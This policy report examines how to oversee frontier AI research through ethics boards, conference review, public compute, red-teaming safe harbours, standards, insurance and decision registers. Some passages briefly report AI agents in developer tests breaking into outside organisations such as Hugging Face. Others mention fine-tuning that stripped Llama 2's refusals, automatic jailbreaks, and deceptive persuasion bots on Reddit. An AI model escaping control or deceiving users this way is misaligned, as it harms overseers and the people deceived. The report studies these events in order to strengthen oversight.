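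Frontier AI meets only the first of these conditions, and only in part. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so few would have to agree to a pause, but each has billions of dollars at stake. Private investors supply most of the money. There are tens of thousands of AI researchers or more, and many can work on a model once its weights are public. The evidence has also moved in the opposite direction, because models have become more dangerous as they have improved.

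Even in biology, the funding conditions did not bind companies that took no NIH money. In 1977, Congress considered several bills to cover these companies but passed none. That same year, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies. This ordinance is also a precedent for AI if Asilomar is one.

An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left some of the largest risks for later. If AI researchers alone design a review process for AI, they could make the same mistake.

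### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford has tried to review the risks to society that its institutional review board leaves out. In its Ethics and Society Review, applicants for certain AI grants describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. The funder first picks proposals on scientific merit. A panel of professors from fields such as computer science, philosophy and medicine then comments on them. The review usually takes a week or two, and the researchers get no money until it is complete.

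Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals, six of them for large grants. It asked for further responses on all six and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the smaller proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. The panel asked for specific safeguards. After a meeting, the researchers promised to explain the sensors' privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations may influence other engineers, but they would not stop a company from copying the sensors without the privacy features.

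Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people named a concrete change they had made, and one was considering making privacy the main subject of the research. Another complained that the last round of questions felt like "busy work".

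The study can't show that the review made any project safer. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. They were also evaluating their own scheme. It would take years to find out whether the projects did less harm, and it may never be possible.

The panel could recommend that the funder reject a proposal, but the funder insisted on making the final decision. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects. Most of the researchers interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though some engineers worried that fear of harm would block important work. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers remain free to look for money elsewhere. This protects academic freedom, but a refusal might therefore only delay a dangerous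 project.

The review has continued, and by November 2024 it had worked with more than 250 researchers (Stanford HAI, 2024). Larger funders could do something similar. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme checked the ethics of every proposal it was considering for funding (*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*). In the United States, the National Science Foundation asked in 2024 how it could build ethical and safety considerations into its grant reviews. One reply was COGR's *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024). These schemes could improve publicly funded AI research, but companies that don't need grants can ignore them.

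### Review at the conference

AI researchers in companies and universities want to publish at the leading conferences, so conferences can influence people whom grant programmes can't. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined 300 and found that they covered subjects including privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific and certain they were.

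The NeurIPS requirement for a broader impact statement at least made thousands of researchers write something about consequences. But *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) reports a small survey of 50 researchers in which many saw the statement as a burden and most spent less than two hours on it. NeurIPS later replaced the statement with a checklist and ethics reviewers. In 2021 the organisers rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others on condition that the authors made changes.

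*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reviews change the research itself. Reviewers at ICLR, another large conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The study compared 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or their authors had withdrawn with later public versions of the same papers.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
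|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. At the next conference they would face new reviewers, who might not know about the flag.

The 17% is only a rough measure of success. Some flags may have been mistaken, and some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. The study would also miss anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. Still, by the time a reviewer sees a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and built the system, and rewriting a paragraph is much less work than starting again. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the main experiments, and want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

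### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

An early review can also fail. The Decoder reported in 2025 that researchers from the University of Zurich had used AI bots to post 1,783 comments over four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI could be. Nobody told the forum's users that they were taking part in an experiment.

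404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found bots with invented personal histories, including one posing as a survivor of sexual assault and another as a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers had another model guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so the bot could tailor its argument.

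A university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, according to Ho (2025). It warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding (404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The researchers could therefore treat its concerns as advice.

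Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning, although the university stood by its approval. The committee planned to review such studies more strictly and to consult online communities first, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

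A binding veto might not have been enough, because the committee might not have used it. Even an American board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and waiving consent doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. The researchers could have argued that Reddit users meet strangers with invented identities every day. A good board would have answered that a fake trauma counsellor can do harm, but a board that knew little about online communities might have accepted the argument.

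### A review board inside an AI company

These schemes differ most in when they act and whether they can refuse.

| | Who appoints it? | When does it act? | Can it say no? | What gives it force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | The institution | Before and during a study | Yes, and officials can't overrule it | Federal funding; drug and device rules |
| Biosafety committee | The institution | Mostly before experiments | Yes | NIH funding |
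| Stanford's review | Stanford | Before the grant is paid | It can recommend refusal | The grant |
| Conference review | The organisers | After most of the research | Yes, but only to publication there | The wish to publish |
| Zurich's committee | The university | Before a study | No | Nothing legally binding |

Companies have shown some interest in similar reviews. Microsoft's research division has had an ethics programme since 2013 that also considers harm to communities, and Bernstein and colleagues say that other firms have approached them. But an AI company that copied the Common Rule's membership requirements would get a weak board. The rule requires only five members, including one outsider, so the company's own people could win every vote by four to one. Universities can tolerate this because a single study rarely matters much to the institution, but at a frontier developer, every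 board member who owned shares would have a financial stake in the next model.

Hiring an outside board is not enough if the company can choose which one. Commercial review boards approve drug and device trials for a fee. In 2009, US government investigators sent three of them a plan to test a surgical gel that did not exist, and one approved it. A regulator should therefore appoint most of an AI board's members for fixed terms, and no executive should be able to dismiss them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent in some of these ways but cannot veto a model.

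The board would also have to act early. A team at a frontier developer can't start without computing power, just as Stanford's researchers can't start without their grant, so the company could withhold it from a large training run, or from a test with reduced safeguards, until the board had approved the work. A delay of a week or two is tolerable before a run that lasts three months, but not before every small experiment, so the board could approve types of routine experiment in advance, on conditions such as monitoring every agent. The Common Rule also lets one experienced board member approve a low-risk study, though only the full board can refuse one.

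After approval, staff would have to report unexpected behaviour immediately. A board that had heard in May about the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in could have suspended the tests. But OpenAI missed several of the warning signs itself, so its staff could not have reported those to a board.

A company could promise to obey its board, then withdraw the promise the first time they disagreed. California's SB 53 would make this slightly harder. If a large developer wrote the board's veto into its published safety framework, overruling the board would break the law, but the company could still amend the framework to remove the veto.

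The US government could require AI companies to have a review board as a condition of federal contracts, much as it did with research grants. However, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in 2026 and kept operating, while most research universities could hardly manage without federal money. So a law would probably have to make the board's refusals binding. The board would then be a licensing authority inside the company. It would have better access to early experiments than an outside regulator, but would be more likely to become too friendly with the staff.

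### Would it become a box-ticking exercise?

Many researchers see ethics review as a form to fill in. *EthicAlly* (2025) summarises complaints from social scientists that committees apply medical rules to research they don't understand and reduce ethics to a "tick box exercise". Frontier developers could have the same problem, especially if reviewers knew little about training models. Staff would learn which answers pass, and a company could cite the board's approval as proof that a badly designed experiment was safe.

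In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) accept much of this criticism and propose that reviewers also examine studies afterwards. This would suit AI companies because they can keep detailed records of what their agents did. A board could randomly pick one in ten approved experiments and compare the application with the records. If the staff had predicted that no agent would reach the internet and one did, the board would know to trust their next prediction less.

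Checklist questions can also be useful if somebody can check the answers. "Does the monitoring system cover this run?" is such a question, whereas "Have you considered the effects on society?" invites an empty answer. If OpenAI had used a form with the monitoring question before the July break-in, somebody would have had to either admit that some runs were unmonitored or sign a false statement.

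## What limits universities, and what could be done about it?

To check a frontier developer's claims, a university needs computing power, permission to test the models, staff who understand them, and funding that doesn't come from the developer. Most universities are short of all four. They also publish slowly and are poorly equipped to keep a dangerous finding secret. Public funding could solve some of these problems, but access to the models depends mainly on the developers.

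### Computing power

Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), and academics often have to borrow it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gives safety researchers free use of a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips, an older model. In September 2025 the cluster had 256 of these chips, and new outside users needed a grant from the funder Schmidt Sciences. A later count was 80 chips.

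An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. In a year, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, 80 chips would deliver:

80 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 40% × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 operations

A frontier training run might need 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold in California's SB 53. The cluster would take:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.1 × 10^23) ≈ 1,600 years

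Testing a finished model takes far less computation, because nobody has to repeat the training. Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and a researcher sets it 10,000 problems that take 10,000 tokens each, or 10^8 tokens in all. At two operations per parameter for each token, that makes:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^19 operations

Chips usually run less efficiently when a model is answering questions than during training. Even at 10% of their maximum speed, the 80 A100s would finish in about nine hours. Testing agents takes longer because a single attempt can use millions of tokens. A thousand attempts of five million tokens each would take the cluster nearly three weeks.

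Researchers can run these tests on their own chips only if the developer has published the model's weights. Otherwise they pay to use the model on the developer's computers. A shortage of chips is therefore a bigger obstacle to research that involves training than to testing. An example of such research is finding out which training methods make a model deceptive.

Some important experiments are cheap. One group that used the Center for AI Safety's cluster showed that a few hundred dollars of further training could cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful requests to below 1%. The finding came up in discussions in the US Congress.

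### Public computers for researchers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The programme gives researchers access to computing time, data and models from public agencies and private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent (GovExec, 2026). NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects.

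In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year for a portal, training and user support. The award does not pay for research or new infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*), so researchers still depend on what NAIRR's partners provide. In 2023 an official task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR's goals include security and trust, but NSF's project count doesn't show how many projects concern safety.

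New York has put much more money into computers. Its Empire AI consortium has ten member institutions and more than $500 million in public and private funding (Governor Hochul's office, *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026). Up to $340 million of that is state capital funding (University at Buffalo, 2025). The consortium's second computer, Beta, cost $40 million and became fully available in August 2026. The governor calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

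Beta has 11 times the training capacity of its predecessor, Alpha, as UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) reports. Alpha has 192 H100 and H200 chips, according to RPI, one of the consortium's members. If each Alpha chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, Beta can deliver:

11 × 192 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 operations a year

At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 19 years, but Beta could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in under five months. Both estimates may be too low, because Alpha started with only 104 chips and the comparison may refer to that smaller machine.

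Projects will have to share Beta. More than 300 were waiting to use it in August, in fields from health care to climate science. If 300 projects shared it equally, each would get about 9 × 10^22 operations a year, less than a third of what the 80 A100s can deliver. Columbia University says a much larger system, Gamma, should be working in the first half of 2028.

California has planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute but has not built it. Under SB 53, a consortium of experts would design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the state provided money for this (California Legislature). The state left CalCompute out of its budget plans in May 2026. An independent group then formed the consortium with the responsible agency's approval and with researchers from seven Californian universities (StateScoop, *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help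 communities keep pace*, 2026). The group, a non-profit also named CalCompute, tried to raise about $13,700 online to write the report.

In November the agency recommended a publicly owned cluster that independent researchers could use to test advanced models, funded by a surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verification organisations. But developers don't have to hire these organisations, and the surcharge would give them another reason not to. A 10% surcharge would pay for one machine like Beta only if developers spent $400 million on verification. General taxation or a compulsory levy would be a better source of money.

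### Permission to test

A safety tester has to try to get past a model's safeguards, but developers' terms of service commonly forbid this. The developer can close the tester's account and might sue. University researchers have had this problem with other technology companies. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform.

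In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. A university or other outside body could vet applicants for the account protection, so that attackers could not simply claim to be researchers. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

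Efforts to protect independent AI safety researchers have had mixed results. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting them from the law on bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought that companies' control of their own platforms was the real obstacle. California's SB 53 left out the protection for researchers that the state's working group had recommended. However, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting the company's timetable for disclosing flaws.

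A safe harbour would probably help most with released models, which the main one in the Hugging Face incident was not.

### After a company grants access

AI companies also give academics free or discounted access to their models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined what happens between winning such access and being able to use it. It reviewed 15 access programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met its criteria, such as having public terms and still taking applications. Frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, ran six of the ten. NAIRR was one of the other four.

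AI models helped to code each programme's documents in two separate passes, using the same ten-part scheme. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements for applicants' universities, but both passes found only three across all ten programmes. Nine of the ten clearly stated who could apply. The documents were much less clear about what happened next:

- Six did not state how long access would last.
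- Seven reported no measure of whether recipients used their access or what they achieved with it.
- In eight or nine, depending on the pass, it was unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university.

The last figure includes every programme whose terms were merely ambiguous. Only one programme counted as a confirmed problem, and only in one of the two passes. The passes agreed on just five of the ten programmes for this measure. Their kappa score was 0.275, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

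Lavinda then described her own case. She had an award for 25 users, but her university required staff to consult its IT service before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether supervised students could use the award with public data and got an automatic ticket number. Eighteen days later, she still had no substantive answer. One case can't show how common such delays are, and Lavinda was not a neutral observer. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be dangerous, so a researcher facing the same delay would have had little time to test it.

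Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many recipients start work, how long they take to start, and whether they are still working after, say, 90 days. Universities could name the person who decides on such requests and set a deadline for an answer. This is probably the easiest remedy for any of the limits on universities, since it needs no new laws or computers.

### Keeping people

Most people with new AI doctorates still go into industry. Hatheway puts the share at nearly 70% in 2026 and attributes it to pay that universities can't match. Professors leave too, and Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's hiring of AI faculty had risen about eightfold since 2006.

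A new assistant professor of computer science in the United States typically earns somewhat over $100,000 for a nine-month academic year. Anthropic has advertised research posts at more than $300,000, not including shares. At the extreme, *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered about $250 million to a young researcher who had recently left a doctoral programme.

Donors can pay for a few researchers to stay at universities. Binghamton University in New York is setting up a Center for AI Responsibility and Research with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state university system. If the university invested the whole gift and spent 4% of it each year, it would have $1.2 million a year. That would cover eight researchers at $150,000 each, but only three at $400,000. Public grants can help too. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute began a fund of more than £15 million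 for outside research on alignment, and academics can apply to it.

Universities don't have to fully match companies' pay, because some researchers will accept less money for the freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers. But that freedom is worth less to a safety researcher who can't access a frontier model, so better access might keep more people in universities than a modest pay rise would. People who leave may continue to work on safety at a company or a non-profit, so the field loses less than universities do.

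### Industry money

Many academics who stay take money from the companies they might need to criticise. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

This shows that such ties are common but doesn't show whether they change anyone's conclusions. Four elite departments may not be typical, and a company may fund professors because they already agree with it. Evidence linking funding to conclusions is stronger in medicine. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. AI research seems to have no comparable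 body of evidence.

Hatheway argues that companies also influence which questions academics study, because academics depend on corporate partnerships for computing power. This is plausible but hard to test, because the best evidence would be studies that nobody carried out.

Universities are also customers of AI companies. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the University of California announced another deal with OpenAI in November 2026 to provide ChatGPT to students. The university is also considering its own alternatives, and the state's community colleges have asked for $21 million to develop some. A supply contract is unlikely to stop a tenured professor from publishing, but it might make administrators less willing to defend one whose research annoys the supplier.

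NeurIPS already asks authors to declare their funding and competing interests. A public register would be more useful than declarations scattered across papers. American drug and device makers must report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database. AI companies could likewise report what they give academics, including free computing and early access to models, which may be worth more to a researcher than cash.

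Disclosure has limits. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not have to, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Weakening researchers' ties to companies would be better. If companies gave computing power to a common pool such as NAIRR and had no say over who received it, researchers would have less reason to please them.

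### Slow review and dangerous results

AI conferences take about four months to review a paper and journals often take longer, by which time a company may have replaced the model. Researchers avoid this delay by posting papers before review. Lavinda followed her request until 27 September 2026 and posted the study that month. Posting it early made the study useful while the programmes were still current, but reviewers might have asked for more human checking of the AI-assisted coding.

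Reviewers could instead approve a test's method before there are results. Researchers could then apply the same test to each new model within days. This would work better for routine measurements, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, than for investigating unexpected incidents.

Secrecy is harder for universities because they exist partly to publish. Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Publishing such a method helps developers fix the weakness, but it also helps attackers exploit it. Computer security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. A delay helps less when research shows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because a software update can't remove that danger.

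Biologists argued over whether to publish potentially dangerous research in full in 2011 and 2012, after two laboratories made bird flu spread between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked them to withhold important details, then reconsidered, and both studies appeared in full. AI researchers would similarly need someone with no stake in the paper who could decide before publication what to withhold.

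They would also need secure places to work. Columbia University says Empire AI is not certified to hold sensitive data such as identifiable medical records, so a developer would be unlikely to store the weights of an unreleased model there. Many American universities also refuse research if the sponsor can block publication. Some run separate laboratories for secret work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and could assess dangerous models there, but outsiders would then see less of the evidence.

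### Would specialist non-profits do it better?

These limits are a reason to leave the oversight of frontier models to specialist non-profits. A non-profit can set its own salaries, hire quickly and keep a company's secrets without breaking university rules. Its staff don't have to teach, and their careers don't depend on regularly publishing original papers. A professor who lectures and supervises doctoral students would find it hard to join a four-month assessment like Apollo Research's at short notice.

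AI companies seem to agree, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named a university among its embedded assessors in autumn 2026. This is weak evidence, because a company may choose the assessors it finds most convenient. The non-profits also rely on developers for access, whereas a tenured professor who works on published models doesn't need a developer's permission.

Non-profits are also too small to do everything. Hatheway wants METR to be part of a network of many independent institutes, based at universities or non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding. A university could give such an institute its own pay scale and a secure building, and let its staff work full-time on evaluation. Venu Govindaraju of the University at Buffalo argues that universities can't outspend the large technology companies but can "out-purpose them" (Dinki and Santos, 2026, *Summit explores AI's role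 as public resource*). A sense of purpose would not, by itself, give them access to developers' systems.

Non-profits are probably the better choice for work inside a company before a release, when a few weeks matter and the evidence is secret. Universities are better placed to develop the tests and to check the non-profits' work. For example, a university team could carry out the repeat assessments that the FRONTIER Act provides for. Working slowly would do little harm in that role, provided the team had a legal right to the same records as the verifier.

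## What can standards bodies, insurers, investors and watchdogs add?

Universities and non-profits can discover that a developer is taking too much risk, but they can't make it stop. Some other institutions can give developers a stronger incentive to be careful. A standards body helps decide what counts as complying with a law, an insurer can refuse cover, and an investor or customer can withhold money. Watchdogs and journalists can damage a company's reputation.

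### How a technical standard gains legal force

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and leaves the technical details to standards. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts a standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat them as complying with the parts of the Act it covers.

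As with the Code of Practice, a company can show its compliance in another way. The EU's top court has ruled that these standards form part of EU law.

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider uses to control how it designs and tests its AI. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 more standards under development, including one on risk management. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays to the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

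To catch up, the standards bodies decided that a delayed draft could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then be left for the next version. If a commenter found a serious flaw, companies could rely on the flawed version until the next one came out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

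These standards don't yet cover frontier models, whose providers rely on the Code of Practice instead. The Act allows a harmonised standard to replace the Code, so a committee like JTC 21 could one day decide how developers test for catastrophic risks.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. An auditor checks that the company has a system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The company largely decides how much risk to accept, and the auditor doesn't certify that any model is safe.

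The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the two have different aims and define "risk" differently. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights.

Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, but its models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the auditor made a mistake, because a company with a sound management system can still misconfigure a test.

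### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other large companies dominate the European committee and push for permissive standards. The campaign group based this on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people involved. The European Commission replied that more than half of the committee's experts surveyed came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. It also argued that the work needs industry's expertise.

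Outsiders can't check either account. The Commission has no official figures, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. An "independent" expert could be a consultant whose main client is an AI company. Publishing every expert's employer and clients would take almost no effort and settle much of the argument.

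A headcount also does not measure how much time each side can spend. A large company can pay several people to attend meetings for years. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, not just those for AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November 2026, six weeks after the first standard came into force. The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act.

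### How insurance could reward safety

Suppose an AI company wants cover for an accident that would cost $500 million and has a 4% chance of happening each year. Better monitoring would halve that chance. The insurer's expected payments would be:

Without monitoring: 4% × $500 million = $20 million a year

With monitoring: 2% × $500 million = $10 million a year

The insurer could reduce the premium by up to $10 million, so monitoring that cost $6 million a year would pay for itself. American nuclear operators have an arrangement of this kind, in which the insurance company they jointly own considers safety ratings from the industry's own inspectors when it sets premiums. But those inspectors have decades of experience with similar plants, and nobody has comparable records for AI.

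### What insurers exclude

Insurers have so far focused more on avoiding AI risks than on pricing them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American organisation unrelated to the ISO behind the 42001 standard, introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in them, but nobody knew how many insurers would use them. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

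State regulators have raised few objections to AI exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that regulators had approved over 41% of filings for these exclusions and rejected less than 1%.

An older insurance policy may cover AI by default if it doesn't exclude it. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a logistics platform that fails and disrupts supply chains, and says cyber or property insurance might cover this. A few companies also sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering one in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial tests.

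Frontier developers have little insurance compared with what they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower.

A blanket exclusion denies cover to careful and careless companies alike, so it doesn't reward safety as a lower premium would. But a company that has to pay for its own accidents may take more care to prevent the ones it can afford. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. That would be more useful, provided safer customers paid less.

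### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

A premium for a $1 trillion AI catastrophe would be little more than a guess, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. An insurer would expect to pay $1 billion a year if it put the yearly chance at 0.1%, but $20 billion if it put the chance at 2%.

Insurers also count on most customers not claiming in the same year. A flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have roughly $750 billion of capital, so a $1 trillion loss could bankrupt all of them.

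The United States partly solved this problem for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' accidents. But the Act limits what operators owe, so it gives them no extra reason to prevent damage above the limit. An AI pool would need a high limit, but it would have far fewer members to share the cost.

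### A register of who said yes

Investors and customers don't have to calculate the chance of a catastrophe before they set conditions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest they ask developers three questions:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

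An acceptable answer has to include a responsible person's name, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop the work. Someone must have used or tested that power, but a company that has never tested it can say so.

The paper's main tool is a decision register. Before acting on an important decision, a developer would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The developer would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full register, while the public would see a summary that named the person who decided but not those who objected. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

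The EU's Code of Practice already makes developers assign responsibility for managing risk. The register would also attach a name to each decision, including a decision to treat an incident as minor. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, and having to sign an entry about it might have made somebody look at it more closely, but only if somebody had realised there was a decision to make.

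Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days and a single team needs 120 days to review each one. The delay grows by 30 days per model, so the team finishes reviewing the fourth model 210 days after it was ready. By then the developer has completed the sixth. Outsiders could see from the published figures that the developer needed a second review team to keep the delay from growing.

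A company could start publishing such records without waiting for its competitors. But according to the paper, publication alone gives nobody outside the company the power to stop anything. That power would take a contract and eventually a law. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

### Would investors and customers insist?

Investors have often pushed in the opposite direction. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and most of the staff pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's computing deals over eleven months could be worth up to $517 billion. Investors who have financed growth on that scale would lose money in a long pause.

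Ordinary shareholders can put proposals to a vote, but they have limited power. In 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI failed with 37.5% of the vote. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote him.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect customers to favour developers who can answer the questions, because a hospital has to defend decisions it makes with AI. This is plausible for misdiagnoses, which harm the hospital's own patients and could lead to lawsuits. But a hospital has much less reason to ask whether the developer's next model might escape during training.

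Universities could still ask for safety commitments when they buy AI services. California State University agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI $16.9 million for 18 months of ChatGPT, or about $11 million a year. That is less than 0.03% of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year. A developer would not delay a model to keep such a contract, but it might agree to name the person who can stop a release and to tell the university about serious incidents. Universities could demand more if many of them bought together.

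Governments are much larger customers and could write the three questions into their contracts, but their interests may conflict with safety. The Pentagon, for example, used its buying power against Anthropic because it wanted fewer limits on the company's model.

### When exposure works

One press investigation quickly changed OpenAI's conduct. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published details of company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from their promises.

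Piper had documents to support a precise accusation. OpenAI could fix the problem without giving up much, and it needed to keep its staff's trust. None of this applied to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

Exposing one company's problems can also lead other companies to find their own. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found the break-ins by its models. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have found them much later or not at all.

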